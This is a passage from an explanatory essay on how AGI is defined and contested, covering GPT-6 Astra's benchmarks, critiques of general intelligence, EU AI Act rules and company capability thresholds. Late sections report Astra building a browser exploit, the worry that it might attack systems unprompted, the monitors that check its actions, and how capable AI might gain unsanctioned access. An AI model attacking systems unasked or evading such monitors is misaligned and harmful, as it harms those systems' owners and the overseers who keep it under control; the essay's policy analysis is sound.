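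But the count of moves starts with the game, so it leaves out everything Astra learned in training. A person who had already played ten thousand puzzle games would also need few moves. Chollet's formula divides by both a system's prior knowledge and its practice, and nobody has measured Astra's prior knowledge.

When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this about Astra: "we are not claiming that it is AGI." The games have fixed rules and definite endings, which staff don't have when a manager asks them for "something better than last year's conference."

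### Weaker results on office work

OpenAI's own figures for Astra are less consistent on tasks that resemble a job. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, it scored 72.6 per cent with credit for partly finished tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task. It scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, another test of computer use, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work.

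Astra still beat every rival whose scores OpenAI reported on those last three tests. On AutomationBench, the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 31.4 per cent. But Fable 5.1 led Astra by 65.0 to 57.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, and by 65.7 to 61.2 on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines several tests. If AGI is defined by breadth, it is hard to see why Astra would qualify and Fable 5.1 would not.

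OpenAI's table doesn't include human scores. An experienced office worker might score 90 per cent on AutomationBench, or 30. The percentages show that Astra leaves much of the work undone, but not whether it does worse than the staff it might replace.

OpenAI has a test, GDPval, that is closer to its charter's definition of AGI because it measures economically valuable work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out that the launch materials left it out. There may be an innocent reason, but OpenAI could be expected to report the result when it suggests it has built AGI.

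### Checking the claim against definitions

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a body for researchers in the field, compared Astra with tests proposed since Turing. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found no generally accepted test for AGI. The paper could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed parts of general intelligence.

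The report also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable, unreleased model had produced the solution, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. Impressive results from several separate systems don't show that one general system exists, and neither would a high score on Nilsson's employment test.

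The next table applies some of the definitions in this history to the results that OpenAI and ARC Prize published in September.

| Definition | What it requires | Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | An open-ended range of tasks, without training for each | Met | They thought the models of 2023 already qualified |
| Morris and colleagues, Emerging AGI | Many non-physical tasks, at about the level of an unskilled person | Met | ChatGPT had this rating in 2023 |
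| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | Met for one kind of game, otherwise not tested | Fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent AGI | The level of the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | Not tested | No comparison with skilled adults across a broad list of tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The level of a well-educated adult on ten abilities | Not tested | The 57% score belongs to GPT-5 |
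| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Not tested | No GDPval result |
| Nilsson | Doing the jobs people do for pay | Not tested | No trial in a range of jobs, and none of physical work |
| METR | Expert-level automation of nearly all non-physical work, including projects lasting months | Probably not met | 41.4% on AutomationBench, and no result for a project of that length |
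| Bach | Learning and reasoning better than people after reading far less | Not met | Training took more than 100,000 processors |

Older models had already met the two easiest definitions of AGI. Astra's launch changed the result only for the ARC Prize definition, and only partly. The definitions that matter most to an employer or a government remain largely untested, so confidently denying that AGI has arrived is as hard to defend as Brockman's claim that it has.

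Some critics were confident anyway. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would eat his hat if people couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is very likely right, but such a gap rules out AGI only if the definition requires a system to have no gaps. Morris and colleagues and OpenAI's charter both define AGI by performance on most tasks, not all.

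Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term, had been using Astra. He told Musser that it only did faster what he could do on his own, and that it lacked a creative spark. This is a rather weak argument against calling Astra AGI, because a machine that could do whatever a skilled professional does, only faster, would meet several of the definitions in the table.

### The claims of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Two days later Elon Musk, whose company also builds AI models, wrote that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. He did not say which model he meant and gave no specific evidence in the post, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

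Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) collected some other users' replies, including one pointing out that a 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training.

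Even if the proof is correct, it is a single achievement in mathematics, whereas superintelligence in Bostrom's sense means far outperforming people at nearly everything. LeCun's examples are therefore a good answer to Musk, but they would be a poorer one to Brockman, since many definitions of AGI leave out physical work.

The same month, Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania stated a definition before giving a verdict, which Brockman and Huang had not done. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he asked whether Anthropic's newest model was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He acknowledged that this leaves out most jobs, in which computer use is only one task among many. He answered "almost". The model still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks, though simple errors were no longer the main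 problem.

Mollick's tests were informal but varied. He asked the model to turn a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console. It studied the code of the keyboard's two control apps, worked out how to change the colour of the keys and detect turns of the knob, and wrote six games that worked at the first attempt. He also told it to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments are planning, then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. The model couldn't establish in an afternoon whether anyone would pay for them.

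## Whether "general intelligence" is a sound concept and a good goal, 2017–2026

Yann LeCun answered Musk's claim about superintelligence by listing things robots can't do, but his more basic objection to AGI is that no intelligence is general, including human intelligence. Other critics object that intelligence has no single scale, that evidence can't settle what counts as AGI, or that researchers should aim at something else. If correct, some of these objections would undermine the distinction between general and narrow systems, while others would only show that "general" is a bad name for one side of it.

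### The no-free-lunch theorem

LeCun's view draws on results that the mathematician David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, some with William Macready. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen, averaged over all possible problems.

Suppose someone notes for three nights whether a neighbour's lamp is on, then predicts the fourth night. There are 16 possible patterns of on and off over four nights. The rules "same as last night" and "the opposite of last night" are each right in 8 of them. So is every other rule, because each three-night history can continue in two ways and a rule predicts only one. A rule can do better only if some patterns are more likely than others.

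Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues argued in February 2026 that the theorem makes true generality impossible. They also argued that a learner spreading a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

But the theorem gives every pattern the same weight, and nearly all long patterns are noise. Fewer than one on–off sequence in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the sequence itself, so in almost all the worlds in the average there is next to nothing to learn. People live in a world with regularities, where lamps are on because somebody is at home and dropped plates fall today as they did yesterday. A method that looks for such regularities would fail in a world of pure noise, but it can work in medicine, law and plumbing, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

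The energy argument assumes that tasks have nothing in common, but someone who has learned arithmetic can use it for accounts, chemistry and carpentry without relearning it for each. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, and warn that it can do harm when they compete for the same parts of a network.

### LeCun against Hassabis

LeCun made the argument on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* in December 2025, calling the concept of general intelligence "complete BS". He said that people are general "in all of the problems that we can imagine", but that there are many problems they can't imagine (quoted in Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, 2025). His main example was chess, which he thinks people play terribly because they can't hold enough positions in memory to search through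 them.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Hassabis conceded any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it learns from. But he argued that brains are general in the same way as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation. He thought a brain or a large AI model could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

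Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is a good answer to the Turing machine argument, under which almost every computer would count as general. The machine that ran MYCIN could have run any other program, given enough memory, but somebody would have had to write that program.

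Hassabis made a better argument, that people invented chess, modern science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. People actually have that breadth, and calling it a sliver doesn't make it less useful. A surgeon who decides whether to operate by checking for ten symptoms could see 1,024 different combinations, and there are 2^1,024, or about 10^308, rules for sorting those combinations into two groups. The surgeon needs one good rule, and nearly all the others are arbitrary lists that nobody would want to learn.

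Chess is weak evidence for LeCun's view that human intelligence is not general, because it concerns skill rather than breadth. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is not objectively good at chess, since programs beat him easily. They are right, but people's breadth is their ability to learn chess at all, along with cooking and tax law. Echolocation, another of their examples, is closer to a real gap, though some blind people learn a crude version by clicking their tongues.

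### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI. A system would have SAI if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure a system's SAI by how fast it learns new skills, and it would not need to have every skill at once.

SAI avoids the no-free-lunch theorem by leaving out useless tasks, although Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't defined "utility". Anyone who defines AGI can do the same, as Chollet did by restricting his measure to the human range. SAI is also more demanding than most definitions of AGI. A machine that could learn every human job and do it better than people would satisfy nearly every definition of AGI that doesn't require it to have those skills from the start.

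A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly noted that LeCun himself denies there is such a thing as AGI but expects machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent". Another commenter thought a reasonable version of his position would be a complaint about the term. That complaint would not remove the distinction from narrow AI, because a machine with SAI could learn to do the laundry and AlphaFold never could.

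Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialized AI systems to outperform general ones, and write that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. Where one system isn't enough, they propose combining several specialized ones, much as Drexler did.

However, a general system can also use specialized programs. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, describes a hypothetical, more competent version of o3, a model that OpenAI had just released. Language models were mediocre at chess, but this one would play at a superhuman level by choosing to download and run a chess engine.

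The case for SAI also includes a prediction that language models will not achieve it. LeCun has argued that a model that produces text one piece at a time will drift from the right answer. If each piece has a chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that all *n* pieces are right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1 per cent, that is 37 per cent for 100 pieces and about 0.004 per cent for 1,000.

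The formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but a model can run its code, see an error message and fix the bug. Mythos's 16-hour time horizon would be very hard to explain if errors accumulated as the formula predicts.

### One scale or many

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *WIRED* magazine, argued in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that intelligence is many separate abilities, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Nobody can arrange a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla in order of intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly pictured all possible minds as points in a space with many dimensions, with the human mind somewhere in a corner.

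A single score for intelligence would be of little use if these abilities were unrelated. In people they are related, which is why many psychologists believe in the common factor *g*. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman found a correlation of 0.67 between schoolchildren's marks in French and mathematics, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

Language models show a similar pattern. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared the scores of dozens of models on standard benchmarks and found that a single dimension accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation. A model's scores in mathematics and general knowledge are therefore a decent guide to how well it writes code.

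But another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed in 1916 that tests can correlate without any general ability behind them. Suppose the French exam draws on six small, independent skills, the mathematics exam also draws on six, and four of these are the same. If all the skills count equally, the correlation is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, exactly what Spearman found. If other pairs of exams shared other skills, every exam would correlate with every other even though no skill contributed to all of them.

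For language models, the correlation can be explained more simply. Developers train larger models on more text with more computing power, and those models get better at nearly everything. Similarly, taller children in a primary school tend to spell better because they are older, but growing taller does not itself improve a child's spelling. The correlation therefore doesn't show that training a model on law will make it better at chemistry.

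The correlations also hold only within the group measured, so they can't help compare a person with a squirrel. They are less useful for comparing the very best models too, since GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on office tasks but lower on Humanity's Last Exam.

Kelly is right that very different minds don't fit on one scale, but "smarter than humans" can still mean something. If a machine were better than people in every one of his dimensions, it would be smarter no matter how much each dimension counted. Kelly thought this would never happen, because engineers always face trade-offs. He pointed out that two hundred years after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

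Kelly's rule that specialists always win is a prediction, and the evidence since 2017 is mixed. Contrary to the rule, general language models have taken over much of the work of programs built only to translate, summarise or answer questions. But a language model that has to win at chess still does better by calling a chess engine than by choosing the moves itself.

Kelly's objection applies to the distinction between narrow and general AI when people treat it as a single scale with humans at one level. It is also a reason to prefer Burnell and colleagues' profile of ten faculties to a single total score. It is a much weaker objection to the idea of breadth, because a machine can be competent in more or fewer of Kelly's dimensions.

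### Whether evidence can settle the question

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the idea of essentially contested concepts, such as art and democracy. Competent speakers disagree endlessly about how to apply these words because people use them to praise something as well as to describe it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies this idea to AGI. When Bubeck and colleagues claimed to see sparks of AGI in GPT-4, for example, critics largely agreed with them about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted.

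The paper also uses five families of definitions and evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on levels of ability, psychologists' lists and learning efficiency did not, and the economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement.

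The paper leaves open whether AGI meets all of Gallie's conditions. One is that the rival parties recognise a shared example they all try to live up to. The obvious candidate is the human mind, which Goldfeder and colleagues refuse to call general. AGI may simply be a word with several meanings. Evidence can then settle each claim once somebody has said which meaning they intend, as Mollick did before he gave his verdict on Fable 5.2, but it can't settle which meaning the word should have.

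Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to prove something stronger. He defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, the probability of meeting each one, a way of scoring, and a budget of time, memory and other resources. A machine has to satisfy nine conditions, including transfer from one task to another and accurately estimating its chance of success. The simplest condition, breadth, requires the machine to reach a certain score on all but a small share of the tasks it meets, say 5 per cent.

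Majumdar concludes that "AGI" is undefined unless the speaker specifies all this, that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can destroy it, and that no procedure can certify it, but the proofs establish rather less than that.

To show that generality depends on the tasks, he takes one task that a machine does well and another that it does badly. He then imagines a world where it meets only the first task, and so passes, and another where it meets only the second, and so fails. But a single task can't test breadth, and the proof gives no reason to think that two broad, sensible mixtures of tasks would produce different verdicts.

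The changes that make a machine lose its AGI status aren't arbitrarily small either. If a machine fails 2 per cent of its tasks and the limit is 5 per cent, it loses that status only when more than 3 per cent of the tasks are replaced with ones it always fails. Only a machine already at the limit could lose its status through a tiny change. A related proof, about rewording and other disturbances, works only if the definition allows no failures, but Majumdar's own definition allows some.

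The result about certification applies Rice's theorem, which the American mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. It implies that no program can correctly decide for every possible program whether it is an AGI. The same is true of deciding whether a program will ever print the letter Q, but programmers can often settle such questions by studying the particular program. If the list of tasks is finite and each has a time limit, an examiner can run the machine on all of them.

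Majumdar also infers that self-improvement is "ill-posed" if it requires a machine to certify that its successor is an AGI. An AI that redesigns its own training code does not need to certify this, because it can check whether the new version does better than the old one.

Chollet's more modest point, that a claim of generality has to specify a range of tasks, still holds. It counts against treating generality as a property a machine simply has or lacks, but it allows the claim that one machine covers far more of a stated range than another.

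Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that vagueness does not make the term "AGI" useless. He compares AGI to the Midwest, a region with vague borders. A driver coming from New York may not know whether she has arrived when she crosses into Ohio, but she knows she is getting closer, and by the time she reaches Iowa nobody will dispute that she is there.

The comparison is useful to someone who needs to prepare for AGI, but less so when money depends on the exact border, as it did while Microsoft's rights were due to lapse at AGI. It also assumes that everyone has the same region in mind and disagrees only about its edges. A machine that learns quickly from few examples and a machine that already does most office work might belong in different regions. If abilities correlate strongly, progress toward one would also bring the other closer, but GPT-5's score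 of zero for storing long-term memories shows how uneven a model's abilities can be.

### Whether researchers should aim at it

A concept can be clear enough to use and still be a bad goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus.** People use the same word and assume that they want the same thing.
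- **Supercharging bad science.** When a goal is vague, almost any result can seem to support it. Researchers have described a model's ability to link objects with their visual context as "imagination", for instance, without checking whether it resembles the human faculty.
- **Presuming value-neutrality.** Choosing which abilities count as intelligence involves social and ethical judgements, which definitions such as Legg and Hutter's present as purely technical.
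- **Goal lottery.** Luck or money decides what researchers pursue. OpenAI's definition, for example, makes economic value the standard.
- **Generality debt.** Developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off decisions they will have to make later. A hospital might buy a general model to sort patients' messages before anyone has decided how many urgent ones it may miss.
- **Normalized exclusion.** Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want more disciplines and communities to take part in setting the field's goals.

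The fifth trap concerns generality most directly. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings researchers give the word, including the number of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it accepts, success on tasks absent from its training, and performance that surprises people. If a developer promises "generality" without choosing among these meanings, people can check very little of that promise.

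Several of the other traps are just as common in narrow research, where teams also chase benchmark records. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention the decades in which the field neglected neural networks while industry invested heavily in expert systems. Expert systems were narrow, so that history supports their call for many different goals better than it supports a case against general ones. They suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings" if the field does want one unifying goal, but that is even harder to define than AGI.

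Kapoor and Narayanan focus on what would happen if somebody achieved AGI. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. The bomb's explosion was unmistakable, and its use changed the world at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI, because no particular level of ability marks its arrival and businesses took decades to reorganise around electricity and computers. They conclude that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

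They also think OpenAI's definition describes the world more than the machine. Whether an AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, which they shouldn't, so no laboratory test of the system could settle the question.

When Brockman and Huang made their claims in September 2026, investors barely reacted, much as this account would predict. But Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2025, when declaring AGI still had consequences under the contract with Microsoft. They also noted that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel, and models have since become much better at operating ordinary software. AI may take decades to change hospitals, but it took a couple of years to change programming, where Anthropic's model now writes most of the company's new code.

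Their argument about safety depends on separating capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which people give it by connecting it to bank accounts, laboratories and other machines. They argue that people can choose to keep AI under supervision however capable it becomes, and that businesses will have good reasons to do so. The distinction is useful, but some capabilities are ways of getting power. A system that is good at persuading people or breaking into computers may gain access that nobody meant to give it.

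Kapoor and Narayanan accept that they could be wrong about runaway self-improvement, and want early warning of it. They point out that a definition of AGI won't provide that warning, because a machine might meet the definition and be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting the definition. Bostrom gives an example of the second case, in which a machine that specializes in coding starts an intelligence explosion.

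Bryson had complained that the name AGI belittled other researchers' work, and critics now also complain that it attracts too much money and attention. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a machine that will solve everything seems to justify whatever it takes to build it. The institute gives the example of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who answered worries about data centres' energy use by saying that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change.

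Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, adds that stories about AGI contradict one another. In a book on AI by Henry Kissinger and others, he finds predictions that AI will bring order and that it will destabilise everything. In logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so Lindsay thinks such stories can justify any policy. That is a fair criticism of a writer who asserts both predictions, but not of someone who is unsure which will come true.

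Dropping the term AGI would not stop any of this. In the 1980s, before anyone had coined the term, the American government spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which made similar promises about broad advances in AI. The AI Now Institute describes the initiative as a recognised failure.

Critics would also lose a useful term if they gave up "AGI". Companies such as OpenAI present AGI as the ultimate aim of AI research, as Scientific American notes, and anyone who wants to oppose, tax or supervise that effort needs a name for it. The AI Now Institute itself cites a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, in which 76 per cent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. To ask that question, the survey's organisers needed a word for what the companies were trying to build.

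## What laws and company safety rules use in place of the distinction, 2023–2026

Survey respondents can each decide what AGI means, but companies need to know whether a law applies to them. The European Union addressed this in its AI Act by regulating models that can do many tasks. The leading AI companies mostly wrote rules about particular dangerous abilities, such as hacking.

### The European definition

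The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has special rules for "general-purpose AI models". Such a model must display "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Other developers must also be able to build it into their own products. The definition requires breadth and modest skill, but a model doesn't have to match human ability, act without supervision or have a mind, so it can qualify without being AGI.

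The Act does not list any tasks. In July 2025 the European Commission, which enforces these rules, published guidelines that use computing power as a rough test. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model meets the test if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can either generate language or make images or video from text. The law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025) that an earlier draft had suggested 10^22.

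Engineers often estimate the training computing of a language model as six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) and each token of training text. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens:

**6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion = about 7.5 × 10^22 operations**

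This model exceeds the draft's figure but not the final one. Another example has only 1 billion parameters but exceeds both figures because its training used 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The amount of computation used in training is only loosely related to how many things a model can do.

The guidelines therefore allow exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech would generate text and exceed the figure, but its task would be too narrow for the definition. A model below the figure can also count if it shows significant generality. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) points out that this phrase remains undefined.

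Two models each used about 2 × 10^24 operations, 20 times the figure. One only turns written descriptions into pictures, and the other, Evo 2 from the Arc Institute in California, reads and writes DNA sequences.

The picture model almost certainly counts as general-purpose. Customers can use it for advertisements, book covers, kitchen designs or fake photographs of politicians, and the Act's introductory text describes such flexibility as typical of general-purpose models. Morris and colleagues had put a similar program, Dall-E 2, in the narrow column of their grid. The classification depends on whether making pictures counts as one task or hundreds.

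Evo 2 probably falls outside the definition. It produces strings of the letters A, C, G and T, which are neither language nor pictures, and the guidelines give weather models as an example of what is likely to be excluded. But Evo 2 can estimate whether a mutation is harmful, locate genes and design new sequences, for organisms from bacteria to humans. A biologist could reasonably call those distinct tasks, so the Commission would have some room to decide either way.

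Stricter rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which may include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Training GPT-4 took roughly twice that many. A company with a model in this class must notify the European Commission, then assess and reduce the risks, which the Commission says include loss of control over the model.

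Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these rules. Under the Act, it can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The rules on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models. If Evo 2 falls outside that definition, the rules can't cover it or any successor that also falls outside it, however dangerous that successor is.

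### Rules about dangerous abilities

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, rates a model separately for each kind of danger. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists these dangers as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, harmful persuasion and AI self-improvement, although OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework in April 2025.

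The ratings for cybersecurity depend on what a model can do with "zero-day" flaws, which are flaws the software's makers don't yet know about. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* explains that a model reaches the High level if it can build working zero-day attacks on well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with a complex and stealthy break-in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways to reach the next level, Critical:

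- The model can find zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, without human help.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, two days before the model's release, OpenAI rated it Critical, a rating it had never given a model before.

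Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of building attacks from known flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had disclosed. In a separate assessment led by experts, it built an attack that took effect when a well-protected browser opened a file, broke out of the browser's protected area and ran commands on the computer.

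This rating did not depend on Astra's results in mathematics and puzzle games, so a program that could only hack would have received it too.

The precautions, however, affect much more than hacking. To prevent misuse, OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests. In a test of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also worried that Astra might attack something without being asked, so it added monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI warned that the monitors might interrupt legitimate work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

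A bookkeeper who asks Astra to reconcile a year's accounts could lose an afternoon's work because the same model is good at breaking into browsers. This could happen because Astra is a general system, and the rating doesn't measure generality. A company could restrict access to a narrow hacking program without disrupting bookkeeping.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, also used thresholds for abilities. In the 2025 version, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and another was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. In May 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 stronger protections against theft and misuse because it could not rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold.

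The threshold for researchers is Nilsson's employment test applied to a single job. That job involves reading papers, writing code, planning experiments and explaining the results, so a model would need fairly broad abilities to do it. Anthropic could test for that breadth without defining general intelligence.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models. The government could then block dangerous models without having to establish whether they were AGI.

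### Abilities that combine, and tools with only one

Separate thresholds for each ability can miss a danger that comes from combining several moderate ones. Suppose a scheme to extort money from a hospital has four steps: choosing an employee to deceive, winning her trust, getting into the network and hiding the ransom. A model that succeeds at each step 70 per cent of the time, independently, will complete the scheme about 24 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A model that always gets into the network but fails at the other three steps will never complete it alone.

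The first model might stay below the Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's framework no longer tracks persuasion as a separate category. OpenAI's condition about end-to-end attacks would cover some such schemes, but only when the target is well protected and the model needs no more than a general goal. A company can write a threshold for a combination only after somebody has thought of it. The toaster designer faced the same difficulty, and lists of abilities address it less well than any other part of the older argument about generality and danger.

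Specialised biological tools raise the opposite problem. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using Evo 2 and its predecessor to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the viruses worked in the laboratory. They are no danger to people, and Evo 2's developers had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. But a less careful group could train a similar tool on those viruses, and it would fail every test of general intelligence described in this history. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies wouldn't cover it either, because they apply only to each company's own models.

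President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, which Evo 2 would have exceeded. This lower threshold didn't depend on whether a model was general, but it was crude, because it would have applied equally to a model that designed crops. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

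### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants generality to remain part of the law. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) takes AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence, meaning competence at cognitive tasks. He thinks the worst dangers arise when a system has a high degree of all three, and that people can manage systems that lack at least one.

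He would discourage the full combination mainly by making it expensive. Developers of such a system would be strictly liable, paying for any harm it did even if they had not been careless. In some cases, executives could face criminal charges. A developer could avoid this by showing that the system was weak, narrow or passive, or by giving sufficient guarantees that people could control it. Developers would also need a licence before building the most capable systems, and a judge could halt work that endangered the public.

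The table applies the three properties to some systems, including two from earlier in this section.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Under Aguirre's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A self-driving car | High | Low | High, at driving | Existing rules for cars, without the extra liability |
| A trustworthy but limited personal assistant | High | High | Low | Lower liability |
| A very capable system that only answers questions | Low | High | High | Lower liability |
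| GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent | High | High | High in some fields | Probably strict liability, unless OpenAI shows it is controllable |
| A tool that designs dangerous viruses on request | Low | Low | High | Lower liability by the general rule, but stricter regulation as an exception |

Astra is a hard case because Aguirre does not specify how much of each property counts as "high". Astra can use almost any software and can attack computers without a person guiding each step. But it completed only 41.4 per cent of the office work in AutomationBench, and Aguirre's full AGI has to match top experts at nearly everything. A court would have to decide three vague questions instead of one. Aguirre would reply that the developer must prove the system safe, so any doubt would count against OpenAI.

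Autonomy is also easy to add. A programmer can write a short program that repeatedly prompts a question-answering model for the next step and carries out its answers. This moves the system from the third row of the table to the fourth without changing the model. Aguirre admits in a footnote that it may be hard to create a very general and capable intelligence that nobody can easily make autonomous. OpenAI's monitors, by contrast, make Astra less autonomous when they stop a task and prompt a user to approve the next action, but only while the monitors are running.

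The exception for virus design comes from another of Aguirre's footnotes, where he says that an expert virology system should probably face more scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive. That is sensible, but it means his three properties don't identify every dangerous system, so he also needs a list of dangerous subjects, much like the companies'.

To prevent superintelligence, Aguirre would add hard limits on computing. No model could use more than 10^27 operations in total, about 50 times what GPT-4's training took, or run faster than 10^20 operations a second. He calls such limits a blunt tool, since they would have to be quite low to stop AGI, and he expects them to become less useful as methods improve. In image recognition, the computing needed for a given result has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same happened with the most capable models, the computing needed would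 fall by a factor of about 98 in five years, and the limit would have to drop to around 10^25 to have the same effect. The Commission's figures would also become less useful as methods improve.

### "Super intelligence" as an official term

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The term had previously referred to AI at the far end of the scale from narrow AI. "The word super is the best word of all and it's the simplest," he explained, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

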